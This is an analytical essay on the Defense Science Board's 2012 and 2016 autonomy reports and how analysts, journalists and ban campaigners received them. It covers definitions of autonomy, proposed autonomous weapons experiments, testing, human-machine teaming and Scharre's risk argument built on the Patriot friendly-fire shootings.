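# How the Defense Science Board's autonomy reports were received in the debate on autonomous weapons

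## What the two reports said about autonomy and weapons

The Defense Science Board (DSB) is a federal advisory committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its panels include people from universities, laboratories, and defense and technology companies, as well as retired senior military officers. The DSB published two studies of military autonomy, in 2012 and 2016. Autonomy here means roughly a system's ability to carry out a function or choose a course of action by itself within set limits. Both studies carry a notice that their conclusions do not necessarily represent the official position of the Department of Defense. The Pentagon does not have to follow the board's recommendations to build, test or buy something.

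The two panels wrote mostly about uses of autonomy that have little to do with killing, such as supply planning, mine clearing, satellite upkeep and sorting surveillance video. But their studies also bear on the narrower and more heated debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (a coalition of non-governmental groups) and a number of states want a treaty banning weapons that leave people too little say over whom the weapons attack. Many of them want to require "meaningful human control" over every use of force, though they disagree about what that would involve. Since 2014, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

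The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* is dated July 2012 and became public some weeks before November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published its first report on what it calls fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2012 panel had stopped gathering information in October 2011 and wrote its report before either document was public. The 2016 panel had read the policy and some of the case for a ban.

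### The 2012 task force

The 2012 report began with a memo of 29 March 2010 from the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official in charge of buying weapons. The memo's premise was that "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" could now go into military systems, and that the services might be limiting new machines with habits carried over from crewed ones. The under secretary gave the task force nine jobs, including reviewing the technology, finding missed opportunities and "more aggressive" applications, assessing autonomy's potential value to adversaries, and anticipating new vulnerabilities. None of the nine was to work out which decisions a person must keep. The Pentagon wanted the task force to produce a roadmap for realizing the battlefield potential of autonomous systems as quickly and efficiently as possible.

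Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory chaired the group. They approved the report on 11 June 2012, and the board's chairman forwarded it on 19 July.

The Defense Science Board's main finding was that the Pentagon "underutilized" autonomy it already had. Aircraft could already take off and land by themselves, follow waypoints, plan a path or fly home after losing their radio link, but the services used these functions inconsistently. The Board blamed poor design, badly coordinated research, and the rush to get unmanned systems into Iraq and Afghanistan before anyone had worked out how to train with them or exactly what they were for. It also told the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy" and to develop new ways of testing them. It argued that unmanned systems were valuable mainly for extending what people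 can do, and much less for replacing them.

The task force defined autonomy as a capability that lets some action of a system be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries," self-governing. It added that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level." This is a reasonable description of 2012 hardware, but it settles very little in the weapons debate, because "some level" could mean that a person approves each shot or only that a person decides to launch the weapon and then stops monitoring it.

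The 2012 report has no chapter on lethal weapons and discusses them only in passages about other subjects. In the section on ground robots, the panel named two main difficulties in combat: crossing terrain and "performing kinetic operations within the Rules of Engagement," meaning using force within the orders that govern when troops may fire. It called the latter a higher-order cognitive skill. It thought an important milestone would be systems to which a commander could delegate specific cognitive functions, possibly different ones as a mission went on. The panel did not say there whether the decision to fire could be one of those functions. Murphy and Shields (2012), in a set of briefing slides from June titled *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, included sensor and weapons management in their chart of functions that some mix of humans and computers performs. This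 also leaves the question open, since managing a weapon can mean anything from checking its status to releasing it.

The 2012 panel faulted the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems for giving too little thought to opponents who field mobile, lethal autonomous machines that cannot fight within treaties and the laws of land warfare. It described "the development of autonomous ground combat systems to counter enemy ground combat systems" as a hard but realistic scenario, and recommended that the Pentagon address it. This is probably the closest the panel came to recommending an autonomous weapon, though "address" might mean either building one or only planning for others to build one.

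The 2012 report's chapter on adversaries includes a list of "self-imposed vulnerabilities." The first entry pairs "overly restrictive rules of engagement" with the legal problems of using unmanned systems for lethal strikes. This is a complaint about legal limits on armed drones, though out of context it can look like a complaint that the law stops robots from killing. Unmanned strikes in 2012 were mostly carried out by Predator and Reaper drones with human crews on the ground. In an appendix, the Defense Science Board described how a sensor operator identified a high-value target and staff at the air operations center decided whether to kill it. The entry is therefore some evidence of the panel's attitude to restraint, but little evidence of its view of machines that choose targets.

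### The 2016 study

The same Pentagon office commissioned the second study in November 2014. It asked the board to identify the science, engineering and policy problems hindering greater operational use of autonomy "across all warfighting domains." Ruth David, a consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute, co-chaired the study. Their panel included people from Amazon, Google, IBM and Boeing. Its briefers included Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. The panel finished gathering information in August 2015. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) is dated June, and the Pentagon released it that August.

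David and Nielsen wrote that autonomy, "fueled by advances in artificial intelligence," had reached a "tipping point" in value. Companies around the world were developing the underlying technology for their own reasons and faster than the military was, so adversaries could get it too. They concluded that the Pentagon had to take "immediate action" to accelerate its own use of autonomy and prepare to counter its use by others. The panel made 26 recommendations: 11 on how the department designs, tests, staffs and governs autonomous systems, ten for demonstration projects, and five for longer-range "stretch problems." It rated the first group as far more important and urgent than any single program. Trust was a theme throughout the recommendations. The panel expected that, except on missions nobody could carry out otherwise, people would not use autonomous systems unless they trusted them to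 work and to avoid "high-regret" consequences.

The Defense Science Board also redefined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to a software algorithm authorized to act "within specific boundaries." An autonomous system must be able to develop courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. A system that follows fixed rules without deviation is only automated.

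A defensive gun that fires at any incoming object above a preset speed counts as autonomous under the 2012 definition, because its action is automatic within programmed boundaries, but not under the 2016 definition. Yet the gun selects and engages targets without a person choosing them, which is what the weapons debate is about. Anyone who cites either study's claims about "autonomy" in that debate has to check that the word covers the same machines.

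### Lethal force and Directive 3000.09

The 2016 panel discussed lethal weapons more directly than its predecessor had, in about two pages on culture, policy and law. It first noted that the overwhelming majority of potential military uses of autonomy are non-lethal, while skepticism is almost entirely about the lethal ones. It then summarized Directive 3000.09 for readers worried about killer robots. The Defense Science Board wrote that the most important points for public concerns were that the directive contains "no proscriptions for the development of lethal autonomous weapon systems" and that anyone developing them would face "a much more rigorous review and approval process."

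The panel set out three categories of weapon from the directive:

- Semi-autonomous weapon systems, for which a human operator selects specific targets and authorizes the attack.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which let a person intervene and, if necessary, stop an engagement. The panel's summary makes an exception for time-critical attacks on platforms or installations.
- Autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them.

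According to the Defense Science Board panel, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires developers to show that a system will perform as intended and resist loss of control, capture or tampering. Systems must be tested extensively before they are fielded. People must exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and any use must comply with domestic and international law, including the law of war. Unlike the board's advice, the directive is binding on the department. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

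The policy the panel described requires weapons to pass a review but rules out no class of weapon in advance. The panel plainly meant this as reassurance, but a campaigner for a ban would read the same sentence as the problem. The defense news site C4ISRNET quoted the sentence when the study came out, a few paragraphs after reporting human rights groups' "grave concern" and an open letter, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, in favor of a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The panel's notes cite that letter and a 2014 paper from Harvard Law School's human rights program that gives 12 arguments for a preemptive ban. The panel treated both as signs of a possible public backlash, for which it wanted the Pentagon to prepare, and did not answer the 12 arguments.

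Elsewhere the panel wrote that most autonomous combat systems "will and should" act under a field commander who exercises direct oversight, and that only humans would have the right to change a mission's parameters or its rules of engagement. These limits concern who sets the terms of a mission, so a machine could respect both and still pick its own target. The Defense Science Board acknowledged in its chapter on cyber security that autonomous systems may decide on consequential actions "up to and, perhaps, including lethality" with little or no human supervision, and it raised this as a reason to worry about hackers.

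### Two weapons projects

Two of the panel's ten demonstration projects come under "force application," the military term for maneuver and attack.

One proposal was for a mobile minefield. An unmanned submarine, possibly close to 100 feet long, would leave a shore base or a ship and navigate on its own to the area of operations. There it would release smaller vehicles, which the Defense Science Board called modular torpedoes, each carrying explosives and target-recognition software. The board called this arrangement "cascaded" and recommended that the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spend an estimated $60 million over three years on an experiment to create "a minefield of autonomous lethal UUVs" (unmanned undersea vehicles).

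The experiment would go in phases. Surface craft would first show that they could detect warships by their radio emissions and engine noise, home in on them and cooperate to hold a chokepoint. A field of torpedoes would then attempt the same under water, where communication is much harder. Last, the large submarine would deliver the field itself. At some point a message would tell the submarine or the torpedoes that it was time to "go active." To keep this covert, the sender might disguise it as passing ships or sea animals. From then on each torpedo would compare what it heard with a database of ship signatures, steer toward an enemy vessel once it recognized one, and set off its charge. (In the trial the charge would be a dummy.)

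People build the signature database, decide where the field goes and, presumably, send the message to go active. The large submarine could also relay communications for "limited minefield control." The panel did not describe anyone approving a particular ship as a target. If the message went only to the submarine, the torpedoes would be live from the moment of release. Under the directive's definitions, this looks like an autonomous weapon system in the full sense. In its defense, an ordinary sea mine also detonates without anyone's approval, and it is much worse at telling a fishing boat from a frigate, which the panel wanted its smart mines to do.

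The comparison with the same study's project for clearing enemy mines is a little awkward, however. There, the Defense Science Board wanted the undersea vehicle to query a remote operator to confirm what it had found, and the operator to keep control of the mine's destruction. It thus included a human check before blowing up a mine but described none before blowing up a crewed ship. Communications may explain some of this, since a covert minefield cannot contact headquarters. But people most want autonomy when communication is unavailable, so this explanation is not very reassuring.

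The other force-application project would give infantry squads their own air support. Between 10 and 40 medium-sized drones, launched from a central base or ship, would hover over small units spread across a large area and offer them surveillance, jamming, navigation signals and strikes. Soldiers would request help by stating an objective through a phone app or an earpiece. The drones would divide the work among themselves, and the soldiers would not have to steer or monitor them. The panel proposed a three-year, $40 million experiment with at least ten aircraft, whose first strike payload would be a "non-lethal proxy."

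For this project, the panel did set a condition on the use of force. The drones should be able to work through jamming and radio silence, with communications with soldiers and commanders "required only when lethal force is a factor." The natural reading is that a person must be reachable before a drone attacks. But the Defense Science Board did not specify what that person would have to communicate. It could be approval of one identified target or general permission to strike whatever threatens the squad. Only approval of a specific target would put the project in the directive's semi-autonomous category.

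In Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton counted only one of the 26 recommendations, the minefield, as involving a machine deciding to kill. That is right if a human approves every drone strike. If the soldiers' request itself counts as permission, there are two.

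## Analysts who used the reports as technical evidence

Several defense and legal analysts read the two studies mainly as technical sources on what autonomous systems could do, how they failed, and how people should work with them. *Technology and Autonomy in Warfare*, a Just Security commentary on the 2016 study, described the two reports together as "the most comprehensive examination of potential military applications of autonomous technology."

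There is a good case for trusting them on this subject. The Pentagon had asked both panels for ways to use more autonomy, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failures. When such a panel reports that military systems are fragile, or that existing tests don't work on them, a skeptic can take the admission more or less at face value. (The panels' claims about benefits deserve more caution.)

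The studies also give specific assessments of what machines could do. In 2012 the Defense Science Board judged that software could recognize well-specified objects under favorable conditions but had only a limited ability to interpret activity over time. Four years later the Defense Science Board (2016) sorted machine abilities by when they might become available. It listed object recognition as already available, and put scene understanding, judgment and understanding of intent among things that "may be available long term." Anyone arguing about whether a machine could tell a combatant from a civilian could use that list. Both assessments are now old, so they are better evidence of what analysts could know at the time than of what machines can do today.

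### Replacing "levels of autonomy"

A scale of "levels of autonomy" ranks machines from full human control to full independence. The military services used such scales as roadmaps for building more capable vehicles, and most of these efforts relied on popularized versions of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's early work for NASA. The Defense Science Board argued in 2012 that the roadmaps were based on a misreading of Sheridan, who wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. A mission has many functions running at once. Software might hold a drone on course while one person studies its video and another decides whether to fire, so the drone has no single level of autonomy.

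The Board also thought the scales did practical damage. Program managers trying to reach the next level add functions to the vehicle and neglect the displays and tools that let an operator see what it is doing. The resulting system is often brittle, performing well in the conditions its designers expected but failing badly outside them. The military then needs more people to make up for what the system can't do.

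The Board proposed that designers look at a system in three ways instead. They list the people involved, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander, and decide which mental tasks each should share with a computer. They repeat this for each phase of the mission, since a drone may need different help at launch, on patrol and on landing. And they check what the added autonomy costs elsewhere, using five trade-offs:

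| Trade-off | What designers balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best result in expected conditions against coping with surprises | Brittleness |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | The system stays locked into the wrong plan |
| Impact | Central against distributed control | Coordination costs too much |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | Too much data, slower decisions |
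| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

Surveillance drones illustrate this. On fitness, the military expected to fly 20 round-the-clock patrols but came to demand 85, with broader sensor coverage. This was more than the system's designers had planned for, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol. On perspectives, the Predator collected so much data that the military needed 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. On responsibility, crews still took off and landed by hand, and the Board thought automating this could reduce 30 percent of the Predator's operating costs.

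The Board gave no drone figures for the other two trade-offs, but hypothetical examples can illustrate them. A route planner that saves computing time by assuming the situation is stable may not detect when its plan stops making sense. A commander who delegates decisions to many aircraft may lose track of the side effects, while one who makes every decision may end up micromanaging the aircraft.

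Researchers who study how people work with machines welcomed the 2012 report. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 article by Bradshaw, Hoffman and two colleagues, named the report as its "immediate catalyst," quoted its case against levels of autonomy at length and commended the Board's "thoughtful work." The endorsement was not very independent, because the report's bibliography includes work by all four researchers. One entry, by Robert Hoffman and David Woods, concerns "five fundamental trade-offs" in how people and machines perform together, and is probably the source of the Board's own five trade-offs. In 2016 the Board in turn cited the article when it wrote that no machine and no person is truly autonomous.

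Bradshaw and colleagues also distinguished between a self-sufficient machine, which can do a job without help, and a self-directed one, which is free from outside control. People under-use a competent machine if they never let it act, and they over-trust a machine if they give it more freedom than its competence warrants. Letting a weapon pick its own targets when it does so badly would be an extreme case of over-trust.

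The researchers were less optimistic than the Board about staffing. The 2012 panel hoped that better designs would let one person run several vehicles. Bradshaw and colleagues replied that more autonomy requires different human expertise and "not always fewer humans." *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) lists reduced manpower among the mythical benefits that distort military buying.

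The framework is useful to the weapons debate mainly because it breaks the vague question of whether a weapon is autonomous into narrower ones: who selects the target, in which phase of the mission, and who can still call off the attack. But it is a design tool and sets no minimum for human control, so a designer could work through all three views and still leave target selection to software.

### Testing software that learns

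The 2012 panel had already disclosed that autonomous systems then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the demands of the wars. It also doubted that anyone should try to prove how a system would behave in a nearly infinite number of situations. It expected hidden assumptions to cause more trouble than anything such a proof covered, and preferred continuous real-world trials.

In 2016 the Defense Science Board went further and called the Pentagon's test methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts." An ordinary test compares what a program does with a known correct answer. A program that learns may change its behavior after the test or find a better answer than the one its testers had in mind. The Pentagon also kept testing during development separate from testing under operational conditions, which made it hard to release software in small steps and correct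 it as users reported problems.

In the panel's alternative, testers would first simulate thousands of cases and measure statistically how often the system meets the required standard. They would then test it in the real world at the limits of its abilities to check the simulation's predictions. The tests would include jamming, cyberattack and other possible enemy actions, and would continue for as long as the system was in use. Groups of machines would be hard to test even if none of them learned, because together they can behave in ways nobody programmed. The panel wanted more research on this.

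The panel suggested starting with military logistics. Software that plans deliveries is fairly easy to grade, because testers know the inventory and the order, and experts can readily judge the plan. If an update makes the plans worse, users can go back to the previous version. The panel hoped to apply the lessons to harder applications. Weapons would surely be among the hardest, because nobody can undo a strike, and experts may disagree about whether it was lawful even when they know everything that happened.

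A Just Security contributor connected the finding to states' duty, under treaty and customary law, to review whether new weapons are lawful. The contributor asked how anyone could review a weapon with too much code to test, and how testers could explain their results to a commander or a legal adviser. The contributor praised the Board for acknowledging the problem and noted that its recommendations were meant to address it. If the weapon keeps learning after a lawyer approves it, though, the approval may not cover the weapon that troops later use. Continuous testing would therefore seem to require continuing legal review as well.

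The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In the same commentary, the contributor asked whether a machine could make this proportionality judgment, especially the part about military advantage, and observed that the Board had not addressed the question. This is right in substance. The Board stated in one sentence that proportionality applies to autonomous weapons, but it did not discuss whether software could assess it. Better testing alone would not answer the question, because testers would first need to agree on what a correct judgment looks like.

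### Trust, teaming and responsibility

The 2012 report drew less commentary. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists had obtained the report, and the federation's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* said the Board was "not calling for the immediate development of Skynet," the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. It also cited the report's warnings about brittle designs and friendly-fire deaths. It quoted an estimate that each drone patrol needed 19 analysts and that new wide-area sensors could raise that number to 2,000.

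The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith's notice of the report has limited significance. In *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, Goldsmith (2012) wrote two short sentences and then quoted a long passage from the journalist Spencer Ackerman's story about operators' distrust of the robots they already had. Goldsmith evidently thought the report worth noticing, but he offered no legal analysis of it.

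Trust was still a theme four years later. *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, by Micah Zenko, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, came out on the day the Board released its second study. Zenko stressed the training of human users and the early use of red teams, independent groups that attack a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. He also wrote that the study "does not make specific recommendations" on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations. The Board proposed no policy on when to use such weapons. But it did recommend the minefield experiment, a trial with dummy charges whose label includes the words "offensive maritime mining," so Zenko's statement is correct only if such a trial doesn't count.

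A Just Security contributor found close cooperation between people and machines the most encouraging part of the 2016 study. The contributor expected every autonomous system in the near future to work with a human to some extent, and thought this might ease some concerns of groups such as Human Rights Watch. Human involvement could also make the machines more useful, since a person can adapt them to circumstances their programmers never considered.

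Human-machine teaming can expand what a machine does without providing a safeguard. The Defense Science Board illustrated teaming with a diagram of two kinds of oversight. In the first, a person confirms the machine's actions and denies any that fall outside its design limits. In the second, a person steps in as needed to allow such actions and so "take advantage of evolving opportunities." The second kind keeps a human involved, but the human's role is to let the machine do more, so anyone who wants teaming as a safeguard should ask which kind is being offered.

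Teaming also makes it harder to decide who is to blame. Just Security's contributor imagined an operator who hands more functions to a machine as a mission becomes more complex. The commander who ordered the mission may not have known how much autonomy the machine would end up with. The contributor thought existing law could cover this, because a superior can be responsible for unlawful behavior they knew or should have known about. But the contributor left several questions open, including whether operators become more or less responsible as they give up control, and what happens if the machine takes control on its own.

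### Scharre's argument about risk

Paul Scharre, the think-tank analyst who had briefed the 2016 panel, made the most thorough case for keeping people involved. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published that February, Scharre (2016) set aside questions of law and morality and assumed that an autonomous weapon could fight lawfully in at least some situations. He then examined how much harm such a weapon could do if it went wrong.

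A weapon's "damage potential," as Scharre called it, depends on how destructive each attack is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to notice the failure and stop it. Since copies of a weapon share software, a military should also add up the damage from all the copies that could fail at once.

Scharre compared several weapons that home in on enemy radars:

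- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar whose location the operator knows or suspects.
- The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself in its one attack.
- A hypothetical drone that asks a person to approve each target could search just as widely, and the person could refuse further attacks after one mistake.
- A fully autonomous version of that drone could go on hitting the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

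All of them could use the same sensor and the same faulty targeting program, but the damage would differ because people have different opportunities to intervene.

The argument then draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." Perrow studied systems such as nuclear power plants, whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly sets off the next, operators have little time to work out what is happening. Accidents in such a system may be rare, but some are inevitable over a long enough period. Scharre argued that war makes this worse, because an enemy will look for failures and try to cause them, and nobody can call a halt the way regulators can in a stock market crash.

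Requiring a person to approve each attack loosens the coupling. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same one at once, as thousands of copies of a program could. Scharre therefore recommended "centaur" teams, named after a form of chess in which a person and a computer play together. Software would do most of the tracking and aiming, while a person would judge whether the attack was justified and stop it if something went wrong. The Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, already works roughly like this. It automatically avoids friendly aircraft, and a person checks every target before the system fires.

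The human is the weak point when people and machines work together. Scharre acknowledged that in very fast chess a person paired with a computer adds nothing and may even do harm, and that some defensive weapons must react too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. In 2016 the Defense Science Board made the related point that people are bad at suddenly taking over from automation in the middle of a problem. Having a person approve each shot avoids some of this difficulty because the person is already involved, but only if they have the time and information to disagree with the machine.

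Scharre concluded that the military need for an autonomous weapon "must be quite high" to justify the risk and that states should develop common rules, but he did not call for a ban. He thought limited self-defense by a drone that had lost contact might be warranted, but found the value of fully autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best."

Much of this resembles the Board's work on autonomy, but Scharre did not cite that work. None of the paper's 91 notes refers to the 2012 report, and the 2016 study came out four months after the paper. Scharre did cite a 2005 Defense Science Board report on the Patriot air defense system and a 2008 one on a bomber that flew across the United States with six nuclear weapons its crew didn't know about. The paper's discussion of how hard it is to test autonomous software relies on the Air Force's chief scientist. The paper is better read as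 a parallel argument than as an application of the Board's findings on autonomy. Scharre may have influenced the 2016 study, since he had briefed its panel.

### The Patriot shootings

The Board and Scharre both drew important evidence from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed everyone aboard.

On March 24, a Patriot mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile. The electronic system that should have identified the plane as friendly failed, and the human operator accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot. The Army then put its Patriots on standby. On April 2, one of them detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator, who either didn't know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode, brought it to "ready." The battery fired, and its missile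 hit a US Navy F/A-18.

John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory studied the friendly-fire shootings by the Patriot missile system. The Defense Science Board cited a chapter by Hawley and Anna Mares in 2012 when it warned that more autonomous systems bring new ways to fail, including deadly friendly fire. Bradshaw and colleagues cited the same chapter. In *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (2014), Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw used the laboratory's review of the shootings as their case study and noted that Patriot was not a unique example. Scharre quoted Hawley on operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" and thanked him for comments on the paper.

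These writers drew different lessons from the case. In 2012 the Board blamed such failures on designs that ignored the trade-offs, and expected better designs to let the military use more autonomy with fewer people. Hawley, writing with Hoffman and colleagues in 2018, emphasized that automation gives operators new tasks that require a high level of training. Scharre agreed that design and training matter but doubted that they could ever be enough.

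Part of Scharre's reason is a calculation based on the Board's 2005 investigation. The Board had estimated that, with 60 Patriot batteries deployed and 41,000 allied flights, a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. Even a weapon that makes a fatal mistake only once in 10,000 encounters would make about 200 over two million encounters.

The shootings complicate the case for human control, however, because a human was involved in both. Scharre answered that people did stop the failures from spreading, whereas a Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept shooting down friendly planes. This seems right, but it is a counterfactual claim, and the Army's first intervention did not prevent the second shooting.

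The Defense Science Board and Scharre mainly disagree about what to do once the known faults are fixed. The Army has since corrected the problems behind both incidents, which supports the Board's confidence in better design. Scharre would say that the next accident will come from a fault nobody has found yet. By 2016 the Board had come close to accepting this, writing that something will go wrong with autonomous systems "sooner or later." It said designers must make sure that a human or machine teammate can step in to correct or stop these systems. Scharre concluded that some weapons should not operate without a human deciding on each attack, unless the military need is great enough to justify the accidents.

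## The criticism that the reports put adoption before restraint

While Scharre asked which weapons a military might be better off without, the Defense Science Board had mostly asked why the military wasn't using more autonomy. Each of its reports on the subject contains a passage that seems to treat other people's objections as obstacles to overcome.

The first numbered section of the Defense Science Board's 2012 report is titled "Misperceptions about Autonomy are Limiting its Adoption." In it, the Board complained that the word "autonomy" makes the press and some military leaders picture computers "making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action." The Board wrote that the reality was quite different, citing human supervision and the limits built into the software. At least one journalist, Sandra Erwin, repeated this message with little change. In her trade-press column, *Expert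 advice to Pentagon: do not fear the robots*, she wrote that the department was letting "timidity and misconceptions" get in the way of technological progress.

The Defense Science Board's 2016 panel went further, writing that "shifting the underlying policy, legal, and cultural framework" was among the most important parts of speeding up adoption. In Recommendation 10, it told three senior officials, including the head of public affairs, to "anticipate cultural objections to the use of autonomy." Every program would need a communications plan explaining its safety measures, such as audit trails and protection against tampering. Officials would also engage the public routinely to build confidence that the department was following treaties and its own policies.

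Recommendation 10 doesn't include any instruction to change a program because of what the public says. The Board also wanted officials to learn from the Army's experience of talking to the public about chemical demilitarization, which is an odd model because the Army was getting rid of those weapons. Opponents of autonomous weapons don't want the military to acquire them in the first place.

### Who made the criticism

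The main publications of the campaigners for a ban, the people most likely to make this criticism, do not mention the Board. *Losing Humanity*, the November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, does not cite the Board in any of its 183 notes. To show where the military was heading, the report relied on planning documents from the Pentagon and the services. In one, the Pentagon looked forward to "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" in unmanned forces. A roadmap for ground vehicles gave full autonomy as the "ultimate goal." In a 2004 plan, the Navy imagined undersea vehicles that could find, target and destroy an enemy "all autonomously."

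These documents were probably better evidence for the campaigners. They came from organizations that buy and operate weapons, while the Board only gives advice, and the 2012 panel had insisted that people supervise all autonomous systems. But the campaigners also left out some useful admissions, such as the Board's disclosure that autonomous systems had been fielded without formal testing.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), an assessment of Directive 3000.09 with eight notes, does not mention the Board either. Nor do any of the 171 notes in Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which came out about four months after the Pentagon released the Board's second study. This omission is more surprising because *Making the Case* expands a 2014 paper, containing 12 arguments for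 a ban, that the Board had cited in that study. Human Rights Watch did cite academic critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Heather Roff, but not for anything about the Board's reports.

The Federation of American Scientists came closest to making this charge explicitly in a single sentence of *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* (2016), where it wrote that the Board had not considered catastrophic failures "in any depth." In the next sentence, it credited the Board with wanting people to be able to tell when a system was no longer working reliably.

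The federation's criticism seems fair. The Defense Science Board named several ways autonomous systems could go wrong. Hackers might cause "inappropriate targeting" or make a system destroy itself, and an enemy might "mis-train" learning software by showing it misleading situations. But the Board did not analyze how much damage each failure could do before anyone stopped it. Scharre had provided such an analysis earlier that year. Human Rights Watch described a case that needed one, in which a single malfunctioning weapon in a swarm could set off a massive attack and the other side could respond in kind. The Board had proposed swarms of cheap machines as one of its five stretch problems.

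The wider charge that the Board put adoption before restraint is therefore mostly inferred from the Board's own words and from campaigners' arguments against similar positions. The charge may still be right, but it shouldn't be attributed to Human Rights Watch as a criticism of these reports.

### The case for the Board

The Board's first defense is that it answered the question it was asked. In 2012 the Pentagon asked about "systemic barriers" to autonomous systems, so the panel naturally wrote about barriers. This defense is weaker for the 2016 report, because that assignment included policy problems. The panel could have concluded that some limits on autonomy were worth keeping even if they slowed adoption.

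A better defense is that the 2012 section on misperceptions is less dismissive than its title, since most of it is about real faults. The Defense Science Board cited poor design, rushed deployment, and commanders who did not understand the trade-offs well enough to avoid unintended consequences. It described all this as "a lack of trust" that the systems would work as intended in every situation. Elsewhere it acknowledged friendly-fire deaths and warned that hidden design choices could lead to "avoidable collateral damage." It attributed some fears in the press and among military leaders to misperception, but operators' distrust largely to inadequate systems.

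The Defense Science Board's 2016 panel also worried that a backlash against autonomous weapons might spread to non-lethal systems and weapons that still need a person to choose the target. It noted that some public statements were careful to object only to *fully* autonomous weapons, but thought people could easily lose sight of the distinction. This is a legitimate worry for a panel that mostly recommended things like better logistics software. It was also a good reason to separate the few contentious weapons from everything else and answer the objections to them, but the panel did not do so.

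The panel's main technical safeguard was to require that people or other machines be able to tell whether a system is within its "envelope of competence," the range of conditions it can handle, and to act if it isn't. The system would monitor its own condition, such as its battery level, and its surroundings, such as ice on a wing or a false GPS signal. It would compare these with its design limits, perhaps by running a simulation during the mission, and alert its teammates when it crossed a limit or was about to. It would also keep a permanent record of the reasoning behind its actions.

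This does restrain the system, but only if it can detect that something is wrong. The Patriot battery that reported a nonexistent missile in 2003 presumably had no internal sign of its mistake. The Board acknowledged that a system's limits depend on the situation and may change. Someone also has to receive the warning, and a torpedo in the Board's covert minefield could not easily contact headquarters. The Board allowed for machine teammates, so other torpedoes might intervene, but they would probably be running the same software and might miss the same problem.

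The Board could also say that restraint was a matter for Directive 3000.09, which it had summarized as imposing a strict review but no outright ban. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic had read the same policy as "in effect a moratorium" with the possibility of waivers. By default, they explained, the 2012 directive let fully autonomous weapons use only non-lethal force, and only against objects. Programs that went beyond this needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development and again before fielding. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive many of the testing and training requirements, but not the legal review.

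Both descriptions of the policy are defensible, because a limit that senior officials can waive is not quite a prohibition. But the Board left the default limit out of its summary, a strange omission for a panel trying to reassure the public. This suggests that the panel was thinking more about what the policy permitted than what it restricted.

### Obstacle or warning

Operators' distrust of a system is a warning to heed if it is accurate and an obstacle to remove if it is not. The 2016 panel came close to saying this. It distinguished trust (people's willingness to rely on a system) from trustworthiness (whether the system deserves it), and wrote that both "over-trust" and "under-trust" lead people to misuse machines, much as Bradshaw and colleagues had argued three years earlier.

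Training should leave operators more confident in what works and less confident in what doesn't, but the Defense Science Board did not always keep to this. In 2012 it wanted training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems," and in 2016 it wanted its demonstration projects to build trust among troops. Building trust is harmless if the system is good but dangerous if it isn't, and a manager whose job is to get the system adopted may not be the best person to tell the difference.

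In one proposal, the Defense Science Board called for red teams to attack designs from the start, so that the military could improve weak concepts or have them "de-selected." This process could end a project, which counts against the claim that the Board only wanted the military to adopt autonomous systems. However, a red team would not normally ask whether the military should have a system that works.

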